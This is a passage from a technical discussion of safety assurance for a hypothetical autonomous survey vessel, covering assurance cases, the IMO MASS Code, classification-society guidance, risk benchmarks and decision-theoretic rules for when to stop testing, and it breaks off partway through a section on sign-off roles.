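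The hull row will soon matter to the Navy. If a company passed the 2026 trials with a surrogate, the surrogate's record in perceiving other ships and choosing a manoeuvre may carry over to the production vessel, provided the software and sensors stay the same. Its record in carrying out the manoeuvre does not carry over, so the first production vessels should repeat the turning and stopping trials with people aboard, both unloaded and with 25 tons of containers on deck, before anyone relies on the distances measured with the surrogate.

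## Evidence standards: the assurance case and comparison with a crewed ship

By its last milestone gate, the hypothetical 50-metre vessel has a record of clean hours, simulated encounters, trials with cooperating boats and tests of its run-time monitor. Each supports a different claim about the vessel, and none alone shows that it is safe enough for the strait. An assurance case is a document that explains how the evidence, taken together, supports that conclusion. British regulators have for decades required similar documents, usually called safety cases, for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways.

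### A case for crossing traffic

An assurance case has five kinds of content:

- Claim: a statement about the system that could turn out to be false.
- Context: the use, place and software version to which the claim applies.
- Evidence: test results, logs, analyses and proofs.
- Argument: the reasons why the evidence supports the claim.
- Assumption: something that the argument needs but the evidence does not establish.

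The owner claims that the vessel keeps clear of crossing traffic in the strait, failing at most once in 100,000 hours. A failure is a pass within half a nautical mile of a crossing vessel, or a manoeuvre that forces that vessel to act. The claim covers one frozen version of the policy, at speeds up to 15 knots and in visibility above three miles. The owner then splits the claim into smaller ones.

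| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The controller makes at most one dangerous error in 1,000 hours | 5,300 clean hours in the strait | The log records every dangerous error |
| No foreseeable arrangement of crossing ships defeats it | A search by an independent team finds no failures, and exposes 20 out of 20 planted faults | Simulated boats appear on radar as real ones do |
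| The simulator predicts real passes well enough | 59 encounters that passed in simulation also pass at sea | The cooperating boats resemble ordinary traffic |
| The monitor and fallback stop 99 percent of dangerous errors | 528 straight rescues | The monitor has a track of the other boat |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives the claimed rate of one failure in 100,000 hours. The search is not part of this calculation. It tests situations that the clean hours may not have included, such as two ferries and a tug converging in a cross-tide. The field trials check the simulator, because the search would be worthless if the simulated vessel turned faster than the real one.

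Suppose that the radar misses some wooden fishing boats, and that one of these boats passes within half a mile about once in 2,000 hours. The vessel would then fail about 50 times as often as the owner claims. The chance of going 5,300 hours without such a pass is 7 percent, so the vessel has probably failed already. But the log counts dangerous errors from the vessel's own radar tracks, so it recorded those hours as clean. The simulations and trials did not test for this failure either, because the simulated boats all appeared on radar and the crews of the trial boats had fitted reflectors that made them visible to it.

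The claim is false even though every piece of evidence in the table is accurate. All four rows depend on the assumption that the radar detects every boat that matters. The shared radar therefore weakens the evidence from the clean hours and the simulations as well as the run-time monitor. A reviewer who reads down the right-hand column has a good chance of noticing this. Checking the assumption takes little extra work, since an escort stayed in sight throughout the traffic stage. Its lookouts can write down every boat they see, and someone can compare their notes with the vessel's log.

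### York's method for learned components

If the comparison shows that some boats were missed, the owner might add a camera and a neural network that detects small craft. The assumption about radar then becomes a claim about a learned component, which needs its own evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this called AMLAS, developed at the University of York. Each of its six stages produces part of the assurance case and the records that support it.

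1. Scoping. The team starts from the hazards of the whole vessel and states what the component must contribute to safety. The camera has to reveal boats that the radar misses, early enough for the vessel to avoid them.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns that duty into requirements that it can check on a model. One covers performance, such as finding 99 percent of those boats at two kilometres. Others cover robustness, such as doing so in low sun, with spray on the lens and with the vessel rolling.
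3. Data management. The team specifies what data it needs and justifies what it collects under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Pictures from a sheltered harbour may not be relevant to the strait. A set without any boats at dusk is incomplete. The data also go into separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. Model learning. The developers train the model, test it internally and record why they chose its type and settings. If they made it more sensitive at the price of more false alarms, the record should explain the trade.
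5. Model verification. The verifiers check the requirements with data that the developers have not used, and with mathematical proof where that is possible. They need more independence from the developers as the consequences of failure get worse.
6. Deployment. The team installs the model and tests it again as part of the vessel, with the real lens, computer and delays. It also has to provide for inputs unlike those in training and for wrong outputs in service.

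Verifying the camera is harder than it seems. By the formula for straight passes, 459 detections in a row show with 99 percent confidence that its detection rate is at least 99 percent. Those detections must be of 459 different boats, because 10,000 frames of 40 boats are mostly evidence about 40 boats. The boats must also be ones the radar missed, seen in the sort of weather in which it missed them.

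Even if the camera passes, the claim is not quite met. Finding 99 percent of the boats the radar misses cuts those failures to one in 200,000 hours. Added to the one in 100,000 hours that the argument already allowed, this makes one failure in about 67,000 hours. Once the owner includes the radar problem in the assurance case, it takes up part of the permitted risk, so failures from other causes have to become rarer.

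AMLAS specifies what a team must justify but leaves the team to decide how much data or testing is enough. It also assumes supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A reinforcement-learning planner has no such examples, so requirements on the simulator and the mix of training encounters have to replace the requirements on data. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues present such an adaptation, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), with a small wheeled vehicle as the example.

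### What the MASS Code requires

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted commercial shipping's first common framework for such evidence, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code), as resolution MSC.595(111). Governments could begin applying it on 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" instead of the "shall" found in binding codes.

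The code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main safety convention for merchant shipping, when the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for their autonomous or remote functions. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it doesn't cover the US Navy's medium vessels. SOLAS counts any ship that isn't a passenger ship as a cargo ship, which would include the 50-metre vessel doing commercial survey work. But a slender hull of that length may well measure less than 500 gross tonnage, and IMO only invites governments to apply the code to such ships "as far as practicable".

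Approval has five steps, which can overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant, whom the code calls the submitter, agrees the evaluation criteria with the flag state and writes a test plan that covers high-risk functions, wrong or unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states. At the end, the submitter summarises why the ship is as safe as a conventional one and links each test report to an item in the plan. These documents come close to an assurance case, with the summary as the argument and the reports as the evidence.

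A ship can begin sea trials on a provisional certificate once its individual systems have passed their tests and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. The certificate covers a stated area and period, and the ship should have extra protection during the trials. Simulation can contribute to the evidence but "should not replace full-scale testing". Under the adopted code, the flag state issues these certificates. Before the code was final, the committee noted a view that it was uncertain whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue them, according to IMO's record of the session.

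The operating envelope covers the whole ship's functions, waters, traffic, weather, communications coverage and division of work between people and software. Each system has a narrower operational design domain and should be able to detect when it is outside that domain. If one camera fails but the ship can still work safely within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and can continue operating. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state, and if that fails, contingency plans apply. The code's template includes a suggested traffic limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles, and the applicant chooses X.

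The risk assessment has to address single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, which would include the radar problem in the owner's case. The protections should be mostly independent of each other, and higher risks should have more of them. An "intolerable" risk is unacceptable even in a fallback state, but the code defines "intolerable" only as neither negligible nor tolerable.

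For testing, the code lists simulation, component tests, integration tests and system tests, and calls for remote operators to take part in realistic scenarios before certification. It does not specify how many hours or encounters the tests must cover, or how many failures are permitted. Two flag states could therefore set very different requirements for the same vessel.

The chapter on software doesn't mention machine learning, which fits IMO's decision to keep the code technology-neutral, but some provisions are much harder to meet with a learned controller than with written rules. Software should be "transparent and explainable" for all its decisions. A strict reading would rule out almost any neural network. However, the same paragraph explains that the purpose of transparency is for the people responsible to understand the technology and how its developers built it, with auditable methods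 and data sources. A submitter could probably meet this softer reading with the records that AMLAS produces. The code also states, in a single sentence, that software should be free of unintended bias, but it doesn't define what bias would mean on a ship.

Software updates are handled better here than under the European equipment rules that Vasanthan and colleagues criticised. An update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require another survey, and the submitter should re-evaluate the description of the ship's operations after any software change. A retrained policy ought to trigger both, although a developer could argue that new weights in the same program do not affect its stability. Flag states would be wise to settle that question before the first such update.

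The code also requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, which would let an investigator see which tracks the planner had. But the minimum storage period is 30 days, and one vessel needs about seven months to collect 5,300 hours. An owner who keeps logs for only 30 days will have deleted most of the evidence by the time the assurance case is ready.

A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene. The master can be ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Command can pass between several masters during a voyage, as long as each has time to learn the situation first and the ship has only one master at a time, as the manning chapter requires. The chapter does not limit a master to one ship, but an owner who wants one master for four vessels in the strait would have to convince the flag state that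 an emergency on one would not leave the other three without anybody ready to take over.

### From a voluntary code to a binding one

IMO plans an experience-building phase, in which governments report how the voluntary code works in practice. The phase has no agreed framework yet because the working group ran out of time in May to design it. The committee passed the task to its next session, listed for mid-December in IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). The draft instructions for that session call for a framework, a reporting template with defined data fields and a specification for the database.

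Work on the binding version begins in 2028. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that it is expected to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. IMO records that several delegations called this schedule unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

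The data fields matter because there will be few ships to report on. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) notes that the number of crewless or remotely operated commercial ships remains limited. Japan's national project, one of the larger efforts, is running trials with four vessels. Four ships running without a break for two years would log about 70,000 hours. If they had no collisions, this would show a collision rate below one in about 23,000 hours, which is much too weak a limit for a comparison with crewed ships.

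A reporting template that covers only accidents would therefore produce almost no useful data by 2030. One that also covers encounters, close passes, human interventions and the software version could show where the systems perform poorly. IMO lists proposals from Japan and One Sea, an industry association, for standardised reporting, though some delegations warned against making the reports too burdensome.

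### What a classification society accepts

Flag states often delegate the detailed checking to classification societies. One of these, DNV, published its guideline DNV-CG-0264, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, in 2018, well before the code. The guideline also aims for a ship at least as safe as a conventional vessel, and starts from a description of the ship's operations and a risk analysis. It uses the term "minimum risk condition" for what the code calls a fallback state.

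The two differ mainly in how they treat novelty. DNV puts unproven technology through a qualification process. The developer breaks the technology into parts, identifies how each could fail, and produces evidence against each failure mode, which can come from analysis, simulator tests, trials or experience in service. A reviewer can check this evidence more easily than a general statement of equivalence by looking for failure modes that have no evidence against them. The process works less well for a learned planner because nobody can list all its failure modes in advance, so part of the list has to come from a search for failures.

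DNV covers learning and simulation largely in separate documents. DNV-RP-0671 deals with the assurance of AI-enabled systems and organises it around claims and evidence, while DNV-RP-0513 deals with whether a simulation model is good enough for its purpose. An applicant using them must still agree a numerical target with somebody. DNV will ask a shipowner more detailed questions than the MASS Code contains, but the shipowner still has to decide what "equivalent" means.

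### As safe as which ship?

The code's standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". "Expected" could mean the safety that the rules require or the safety that real ships achieve. The rules require a crew to keep a proper lookout at all times, but real crews sometimes fall asleep, so a vessel faces a far stricter test if it is compared with the rules than if it is compared with the accident record.

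An owner who chooses the record as the benchmark has few collisions to work from. Crewed survey ships like the 50-metre vessel have had two in 400,000 hours in the strait, an average of one in 200,000 hours. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 63,000 hours and one in 1.1 million, so the benchmark is uncertain by a factor of about 18 before anyone has tested the unmanned vessel. Adding more kinds of ship narrows the range but makes the comparison less relevant. The average also includes badly run ships, so an owner replacing a good crew should compare the software with that crew.

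The choice of unit can also decide which vessel looks safer. If the strait is 90 nautical miles long, a crewed ship at 18 knots gets through in five hours. An unmanned vessel that slows to 9 knots to give its software more time takes ten. If both have the same collision rate per hour, the unmanned vessel has twice as many collisions per transit. A ferry company would care about collisions per transit or per year, while a developer might prefer the hourly rate because the extra hours at sea do not raise it.

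The comparison also has to separate the people at risk. These invented figures give deaths per million hours.

| | Crewed ship | Unmanned vessel |
|---|---|---|
| People on board | 4 | 0 |
| People on other vessels | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

The total falls by 60 percent, mostly because there is no crew to fall overboard or die in an engine-room fire. That is a real benefit, but the danger to everyone else doubles. The people in the fishing boats gain nothing from the crew's absence, and the vessel could hardly be called as safe for them as the ship it replaced. The owner should report both rows and show that the second is no worse than for the crewed ship.

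New kinds of accident are even harder to compare. An unmanned vessel might drift across a shipping lane because its satellite link failed, or ten might make the same wrong turn on the same night because they received the same update. If the comparison includes only accidents that crewed ships also have, it ignores these. If it forbids any accident that crewed ships don't have, no unmanned vessel can pass, however many lives it saves. It is more sensible to estimate how often the new accidents would happen, convert them into the same measure of harm and add them to the total. Failures across a whole fleet should also have a separate limit, because ten collisions on one night would overwhelm the rescue services.

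Collision counts miss some kinds of harm. A vessel that sails past a life raft without hitting anything has still failed to give the help expected of every merchant crew. The code has separate chapters on fire, search and rescue, towing and other functions, each with its own goal. This limits how far an applicant can use excellent collision avoidance to make up for a ship's inability to help people in distress.

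### A fixed limit, or every reasonable precaution

An absolute limit on risk removes the need to find a comparable ship. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that an activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. IMO uses the same figure for passengers in its guidelines on formal safety assessment.

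Suppose the vessel meets its strait target of one failure in 100,000 hours, one failure in ten kills somebody on another boat, and 2,000 people use the strait every day. Ten vessels running all year would expose each of those people to an annual risk of death of about one in 23,000, which is within the limit. Thirty identical vessels would raise it to about one in 7,600, which is over the limit. Both fleets would pass a per-hour comparison, so a regulator who uses only the equivalence standard may not notice the risk growing as owners add ships.

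A fixed limit gives an owner who already meets it no reason to improve. British law therefore also requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court decision, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

A second radar might cost $400,000 over ten years and halve the vessel's failure rate. In ten years of continuous running, it would prevent about 0.44 failures, and so about 0.044 fatal collisions. If each fatal collision costs $8 million ($3 million for the life and $5 million for the damage), the benefit is about $350,000. A plain cost-benefit test would reject the radar, but the British test requires it because $400,000 is not grossly more than $350,000. An owner who only had to match a conventional ship or stay under a limit could omit the radar.

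This test can allow a severe risk if the remedy is expensive enough, so British regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk. Combining all three standards would suit the 50-metre vessel better than any one of them: a limit on the risk to people in the strait, a comparison with crewed ships for the danger to other vessels, and every further precaution that passes the cost test. The MASS Code has traces of all three, since it also requires owners to eliminate hazards "wherever possible" and to avoid intolerable risk. But its only general standard is the comparison with a conventional ship, and it gives no figure for any of the three.

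### When the case becomes advocacy

The vessel's owner writes the assurance case, usually after spending a great deal on the vessel. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe.

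The best-known example is a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They left many hazards open or unclassified. An independent adviser was supposed to catch such failings but approved the work without examining it properly.

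Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was badly done, and that the same people would have done no better with a checklist. That is fair but incomplete, because the pressure behind the bad work is ordinary, and any owner who has ordered ten hulls before the safety case is finished would face it. People also took the long record of safe flying as evidence of safety, as they can with a large total of sea miles for a vessel.

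Independent review helps only if the reviewers can run their own tests and lose nothing by rejecting the assurance case. The MASS Code allows third-party verification but doesn't require it, and the shipowner normally pays the classification society. For the 50-metre vessel, the reviewers should have the logs, the simulator and a copy of the control policy, and their fee shouldn't depend on the result or the delivery date. The owner can test the reviewers by planting a few errors in the draft case and counting how many they find.

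Asking people to record the evidence against the claim is probably the more useful remedy, because it changes what the authors do while they are writing. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), call a reason to doubt part of a case a "defeater" and want authors to record each one along with what they did about it. Nothing in the MASS Code's approval process tells a submitter to do this. For crossing traffic, the record might look like this:

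| Reason to doubt the claim | How the team looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The radar misses wooden boats | Compared the log with the escort's sightings | Two boats missed, so the claim is withdrawn until the camera passes |
| Ferries kept clear because of the escort | Moved the escort five miles back for 200 hours | Passes slightly closer, none within half a mile |
| Planted errors are easier to stop than real ones | Replayed the controller's worst simulated errors | 3 of 400 not stopped, still under investigation |
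| The policy fails in a narrow range of bearings | Ran a dense search around the smallest margins | No failure found in 50,000 runs |

An authority reading this can see how hard the team looked and what remains unresolved. The unstopped errors in the third row matter a good deal because the claim requires the monitor to stop 99 percent of errors. It stopped 99.25 percent of the 400, but at 95 percent confidence that result shows only that it stops at least about 98 percent of errors like these. A case that reported the 528 successful rescues and left out this replay would have looked stronger.

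## When another round of testing is worth the delay

The owner of the 50-metre vessel could send it to the strait now, or spend another fortnight finding out why the monitor failed to stop three of 400 replayed errors. In 1994, American defence testers held a symposium on the question "How much testing is enough?" A review 25 years later by the Institute for Defense Analyses describes pressure on testers both to give decision-makers more accurate information and to get new equipment into the field faster. Extra tests usually improve the information but delay the equipment, so the owner needs a way to decide when to stop.

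### What one more round is worth

In the simplest model, a round of testing pays off only if it finds a serious defect that the owner can repair before it does harm. The net value of a round is

*V* = *p* × *d* × (*L* − *R*) − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the controller has a serious defect, and *d* is the chance that a round of testing finds the defect if it exists. *L* is the loss from deploying with the defect, *R* is the cost of repair, and *c* is the cost of the round, including the delay.

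Suppose a learned controller has a 10 percent chance of having a serious defect, and a round of testing finds the defect 60 percent of the time if there is one. Deploying with the defect costs $40 million, the price of the vessel. Repairing it costs $5 million, which covers retraining the controller and repeating earlier tests. A round takes 15 days and costs $500,000, with $200,000 going to boats, staff and analysis and $300,000 to chartering a crewed survey ship in the meantime. The rounds are independent, so each has the same chance of finding a defect that earlier rounds missed, and there are no false alarms.

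The first round of testing is worth 0.10 × 0.60 × $35 million, or $2.1 million, before subtracting its cost. If it finds nothing, the chance of a defect falls from 10 percent to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90), or about 4.3 percent, so the next round is worth less.

| Rounds | Chance of a defect before the last round | Value of the last round, before its cost | Expected total cost of this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
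| None | – | – | $4.00 million |
| One | 10 percent | $2.1 million | $2.40 million |
| Two | 4.3 percent | $0.89 million | $2.03 million |
| Three | 1.7 percent | $0.37 million | $2.15 million |

The last column shows the total expected cost of tests, repairs and losses. The owner should stop after two clean rounds, because a third would cost $500,000 and be worth only $370,000. Another round is worthwhile as long as the chance of a defect is above *c* / (*d* × (*L* − *R*)), which is 2.4 percent here. Running one round too many adds only about $120,000 to the expected cost, while skipping the tests nearly doubles it.

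Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed (2024), in *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory*, apply the same reasoning to a larger purchase. They work at Metron, which is developing a tool for such calculations. In their example, a defence system costs $400 million to build and is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or nothing. Buying it untested has an expected value of $100 million. A $20 million test that reveals the system's worth raises the expected value to $280 million after the cost of the test, because the buyer then builds the system only if it is worth $1 billion.

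Another round of testing is valuable only because it might lead the owner to reject a bad system. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) gives the general rule that if one option is best under every possible result, the test has no value to the decision, and its cost makes it a net loss. An owner who has promised to sail on 1 June whatever the results should therefore either cancel the tests or withdraw the promise. The same paper warns that valuing tests one at a time can miss tests that are useful only together. For example, if a flag state wants 59 straight passes, a single pass will not change its decision, so the owner has to value all 59 tests together.

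### How far the answer moves

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different stopping points.

| Assumption changed | Value of the first round, before its cost | Rounds worth paying for | Chance of a defect after that many clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.1 million | 2 | 1.7 percent |
| The defect also kills five people, at $3 million each | $3.0 million | 3 | 0.7 percent |
| Ten vessels share the defect, nine still being built | $23.7 million | 5 | 0.1 percent |
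| Ten vessels share the defect, all ready to sail | $23.7 million | 3 | 0.7 percent |
| A round finds 10 percent of defects | $0.35 million | 0 | 10 percent |
| A round finds 30 percent of defects | $1.05 million | 3 | 3.7 percent |
| A round finds 90 percent of defects | $3.15 million | 1 | 1.1 percent |

The owner would still stop after three rounds if each life were valued at $10 million instead of $3 million. The fleet rows assume that the defect eventually sinks all ten vessels and that one software repair fixes all of them. When all ten are ready to sail, each round delays them all and costs $3.2 million instead of $500,000, so the owner stops sooner.

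The number of rounds worth running rises and then falls as the test improves. A very weak test isn't worth running, a mediocre one is worth repeating, and a strong one needs to be run only once. The formula gives zero rounds in the 10 percent row only because the available test is so poor, so an owner in that row should look for a better one.

The independence assumption matters most when a round repeats the same kind of test. Suppose every round would find the same 60 percent of defects and miss the other 40 percent. The first round is still worth $2.1 million. If it finds no defect, there is still a 4.3 percent chance that one exists, but a second round is worth nothing, so the owner should switch to a different search method or a different stretch of water.

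False alarms also reduce the value of another round. If one in ten rounds on a sound vessel leads to a needless $5 million retraining, the value of the second round drops from $890,000 to about $510,000, barely more than the round costs.

### Stopping without a price on failure

Owners who cannot agree on the cost of a failure can instead test until new kinds of failure become unlikely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop that lets the tester check the result after every run, which the zero-failure formula for hours at sea doesn't allow.

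Their method works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least *u*. In a simplified version, a gambler's stake starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1 + *u* after every run without a new kind of failure. If the claim is true, the bets do not favour the gambler, so the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Once the stake reaches 20, the tester can reject the claim with 95 percent confidence. For *u* = 1 in 1,000, that takes about 3,000 runs without a new kind of failure. In this version, a new kind of failure nearly wipes out the stake, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times.

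Repeatedly checking whether to stop can end a search too early. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tested an automated driving system against cars cutting in and checked two stopping indicators every 250 samples. One indicator passed its threshold several times while the search was still inadequate. The other kept the search going until 2,750 samples, when a separate reference measure confirmed that coverage was adequate.

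Li and colleagues' main result assumes that test inputs are independent and drawn from real use, though they extend it to inputs drawn from a different distribution. Retraining resets the test count, just as it resets the count of hours at sea. The tester also has to choose *u*, and under the rule a scraped hull counts as much as a sinking unless the tester includes only serious failures.

Testing at sea can itself cause harm, as when a support boat capsized during a Navy test in 2025, and that harm belongs in *c*. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) model a manufacturer that gains a reward for demonstrating safety and incurs a penalty for each hazardous event during testing. Suppose past tests have shown a higher rate of hazardous events than the limit, and only the immediate reward counts. At 95 percent confidence,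 more testing then makes sense only if the reward is at least 1,800 times the penalty for one event. They consider that ratio unrealistic, especially when the events are deaths. Such a manufacturer should improve the system before testing it further.

Morton and colleagues also find that earlier evidence increases the amount of testing needed when it puts the rate right at the limit. A mediocre record in simulation should therefore lead to more sea trials. Relevant experience reduces the amount of testing needed if it points to a rate well below the limit and assessors trust it.

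### What delay costs

The best-known argument for deploying early comes from cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that projects road deaths from how fast automated cars spread, how safe they are at first and how quickly they improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports results for 500 scenarios. In one, cars 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, the cars save 580,000. Over the long term, early introduction saved more lives in every scenario.

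RAND's case for early deployment is that human drivers go on killing people during the wait, and that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and says this did not influence the work. The more serious weakness is that the early policy requires someone to know that the cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers, and RAND concedes that no accepted method can establish this.

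Deploying slightly safer vehicles prevents far fewer accidents at sea than on roads. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so a 10 percent improvement across all cars would save about 3,700 lives a year. If crewed survey ships have one collision in 200,000 hours, ten unmanned vessels that are 10 percent safer would prevent one collision about every 23 years. Delaying their deployment by a few months therefore adds very little risk. Nobody could confirm the improvement from accident records either, because reliably comparing two rates that close takes more than 1,000 collisions in each group.

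Small fleets also gather experience slowly, and a frozen policy doesn't improve until its developers retrain and retest it. The vessel can collect the same data with an escort in sight, so the need for experience is a good reason to operate it under supervision and only a weak reason to end that supervision.

A total of lives saved also does not show who bears the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that "safer than a human driver" should take into account whether people such as pedestrians face more danger than before. A car buyer at least shares the risk of a crash, but a collision with an unmanned vessel can injure only people on other vessels, who did not choose to take that risk.

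The argument from the alternative does apply here, particularly to navies, because crewed ships have to do the work until unmanned vessels arrive. The US Navy wants to go from four unmanned surface vessels to 30 in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, according to Military Times. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports the views of the Navy's second most senior officer on what medium vessels could add to the fleet.

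Suppose a crewed ship patrols in the 50-metre vessel's place during each 15-day round of testing. In peacetime, the chance of an attack that kills 40 people might be one in 5,000 per round. At $3 million a life, that adds $24,000 to the cost of delay. In a war, the chance might be one in 50, which adds $2.4 million, more than the $2.1 million that even the first round is worth. This assumes that the unmanned vessel can take over the whole patrol and that the enemy has not discovered its defect.

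### What waiting protects

An owner who waits can still deploy next month, but an owner whose defective vessel kills a fishing crew cannot undo the deaths. The formula leaves out part of this difference because it averages losses. It gives a 10 percent chance of losing $400 million the same weight as a certain loss of $40 million, though the larger loss might bankrupt a survey company.

Identical vessels make such large losses more likely because they can all fail together, as Sparrow and colleagues warned. If ten hulls share a single defect that has a 10 percent chance of existing, the expected loss is $40 million, the same as if each hull had an independent 10 percent chance of its own defect. But if the Navy needs at least seven of the ten at sea, it would fall short 10 percent of the time with the shared defect and 1.3 percent of the time with independent ones.

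Using different software on each vessel would reduce that danger, but ten vessels would then need ten test campaigns instead of one. Vessels can also share a weakness outside their software. In August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen unmanned vessels drifting off California and stopped a Navy test for almost an hour, as Jeans (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. More tests of the collision-avoidance planner would not have revealed the vessels' dependence on Starlink.

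A cheaper precaution is to send two vessels first and hold back eight, which limits the initial loss to $80 million. The two have to stay out long enough to expose the defect. If it appears once in 10,000 hours, they have only a 35 percent chance of doing so in three months.

An accident can also damage trust in unmanned vessels, which could take vessels that weren't involved out of use. Kalra herself told RAND that a backlash against one crash could halt the self-driving car industry, and that the right time to deploy the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. A good safety record may not restore trust quickly. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites the robotaxi company Waymo's claim, based on its own data, that its vehicles have 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human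 drivers. The institute also cites a survey in which 13 percent of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 61 percent said they would be afraid to ride in one.

The calculation can include lost trust as part of *L*. If coastal states or allies barred all ten vessels for a year after an accident, chartering replacements at $20,000 a day each would cost $73 million. Adding that to the $40 million loss makes a third round worthwhile.

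### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can measure the 10 percent chance of a defect directly, and the people best placed to estimate it often have a stake in the answer. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) describes programme managers who earn promotion by reaching the next milestone and tend to treat defects as problems to fix later. It adds that programmes in serious trouble may have the smallest test budgets, because the money goes to development. A manager who thinks each round costs $1 million instead of $500,000 will stop after one. Ferry and colleagues find that it is hard to get officials to state even the value of success, because doing so exposes hidden assumptions.

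To collect expert estimates carefully, the organiser first defines the fault in terms an outsider could apply later, such as "a fault that would cause a collision or the loss of the vessel within 10,000 hours". The organiser then asks developers, mariners and independent testers separately, so that they cannot influence each other, and records each person's range of estimates and reasons. The experts then compare reasons and may revise their estimates, but the organiser keeps the originals.

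Several checks are possible:

- Past cases. If an engineer gave 20 earlier controllers a 10 percent chance of a defect each and five had one, the engineer is probably too optimistic. Five or more would turn up only about 4 percent of the time if the estimates were right.
- Quick predictions. Experts can forecast how many of the next 500 simulated encounters the controller will fail, and the organiser can score them the same day. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.
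- Consistency. Someone who starts at 10 percent and drops to 1 percent after one clean round is assuming that the round finds 91 percent of defects, and should have to defend that figure.
- Planted faults. If a round finds 12 of 20, the detection rate for faults like those is probably between 36 and 81 percent. The stopping point is three rounds at the bottom of that range and two at the top.

Good forecasts of simulator failures don't guarantee good forecasts of rare accidents at sea, so even a well-checked estimate should keep a wide range.

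### When plausible inputs give opposite answers

Suppose the developers put the chance of a defect at 5 percent and the independent testers put it at 30 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the developers should want one round of testing and the testers four. The owner can work out how much worse four rounds would be than one if the developers were right, and how much worse one round would be than four if the testers were right.

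| Planned rounds | Extra expected cost if 5 percent is right | Extra expected cost if 30 percent is right |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | $2.79 million |
| Two | $0.07 million | $0.68 million |
| Three | $0.38 million | $0.04 million |
| Four | $0.79 million | None |

Three rounds of testing is the safest choice because it wastes at most $380,000 whichever group is right, so the owner can choose it without settling their disagreement.

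Sometimes no plan does tolerably well under both views, for example when a commander expects an attack within days and the testers expect a collision. It then helps to find which estimate would change the decision if it were wrong. If it is the share of faults that testing catches, planting another 50 faults in the simulator may settle the question faster than a full round of tests at sea. If it is the chance of an attack, more testing won't help, and the commander should ask for better intelligence.

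A narrower deployment may also avoid the conflict. The vessel could patrol far offshore, where its supervisor has time to step in, while testing for the strait continues. If the disagreement is about how much danger to impose on a fishing crew for a navy's benefit, further measurement won't resolve it, and someone with the authority to accept that danger has to decide.

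## Sign-off: who accepts the risk, and how allies and other seafarers shape the threshold

Before the hypothetical 50-metre vessel enters the strait, a named authority has to sign off, which means recording a decision to accept the residual risk and allow a stated use. Testers, surveyors, sailors and officials will all have had a say by then, and they can easily misunderstand what role each of them had in the decision.

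### Evidence, advice, vetoes and acceptance

It helps to keep four roles apart:

- Giving evidence: the test team reports that the run-time monitor stopped 397 of 400 replayed errors. It does not decide whether that is enough.
- Giving advice: a ferry captain who watched the trials recommends keeping the vessel out of the strait on summer weekends. The signatory can reject the recommendation but should record why.
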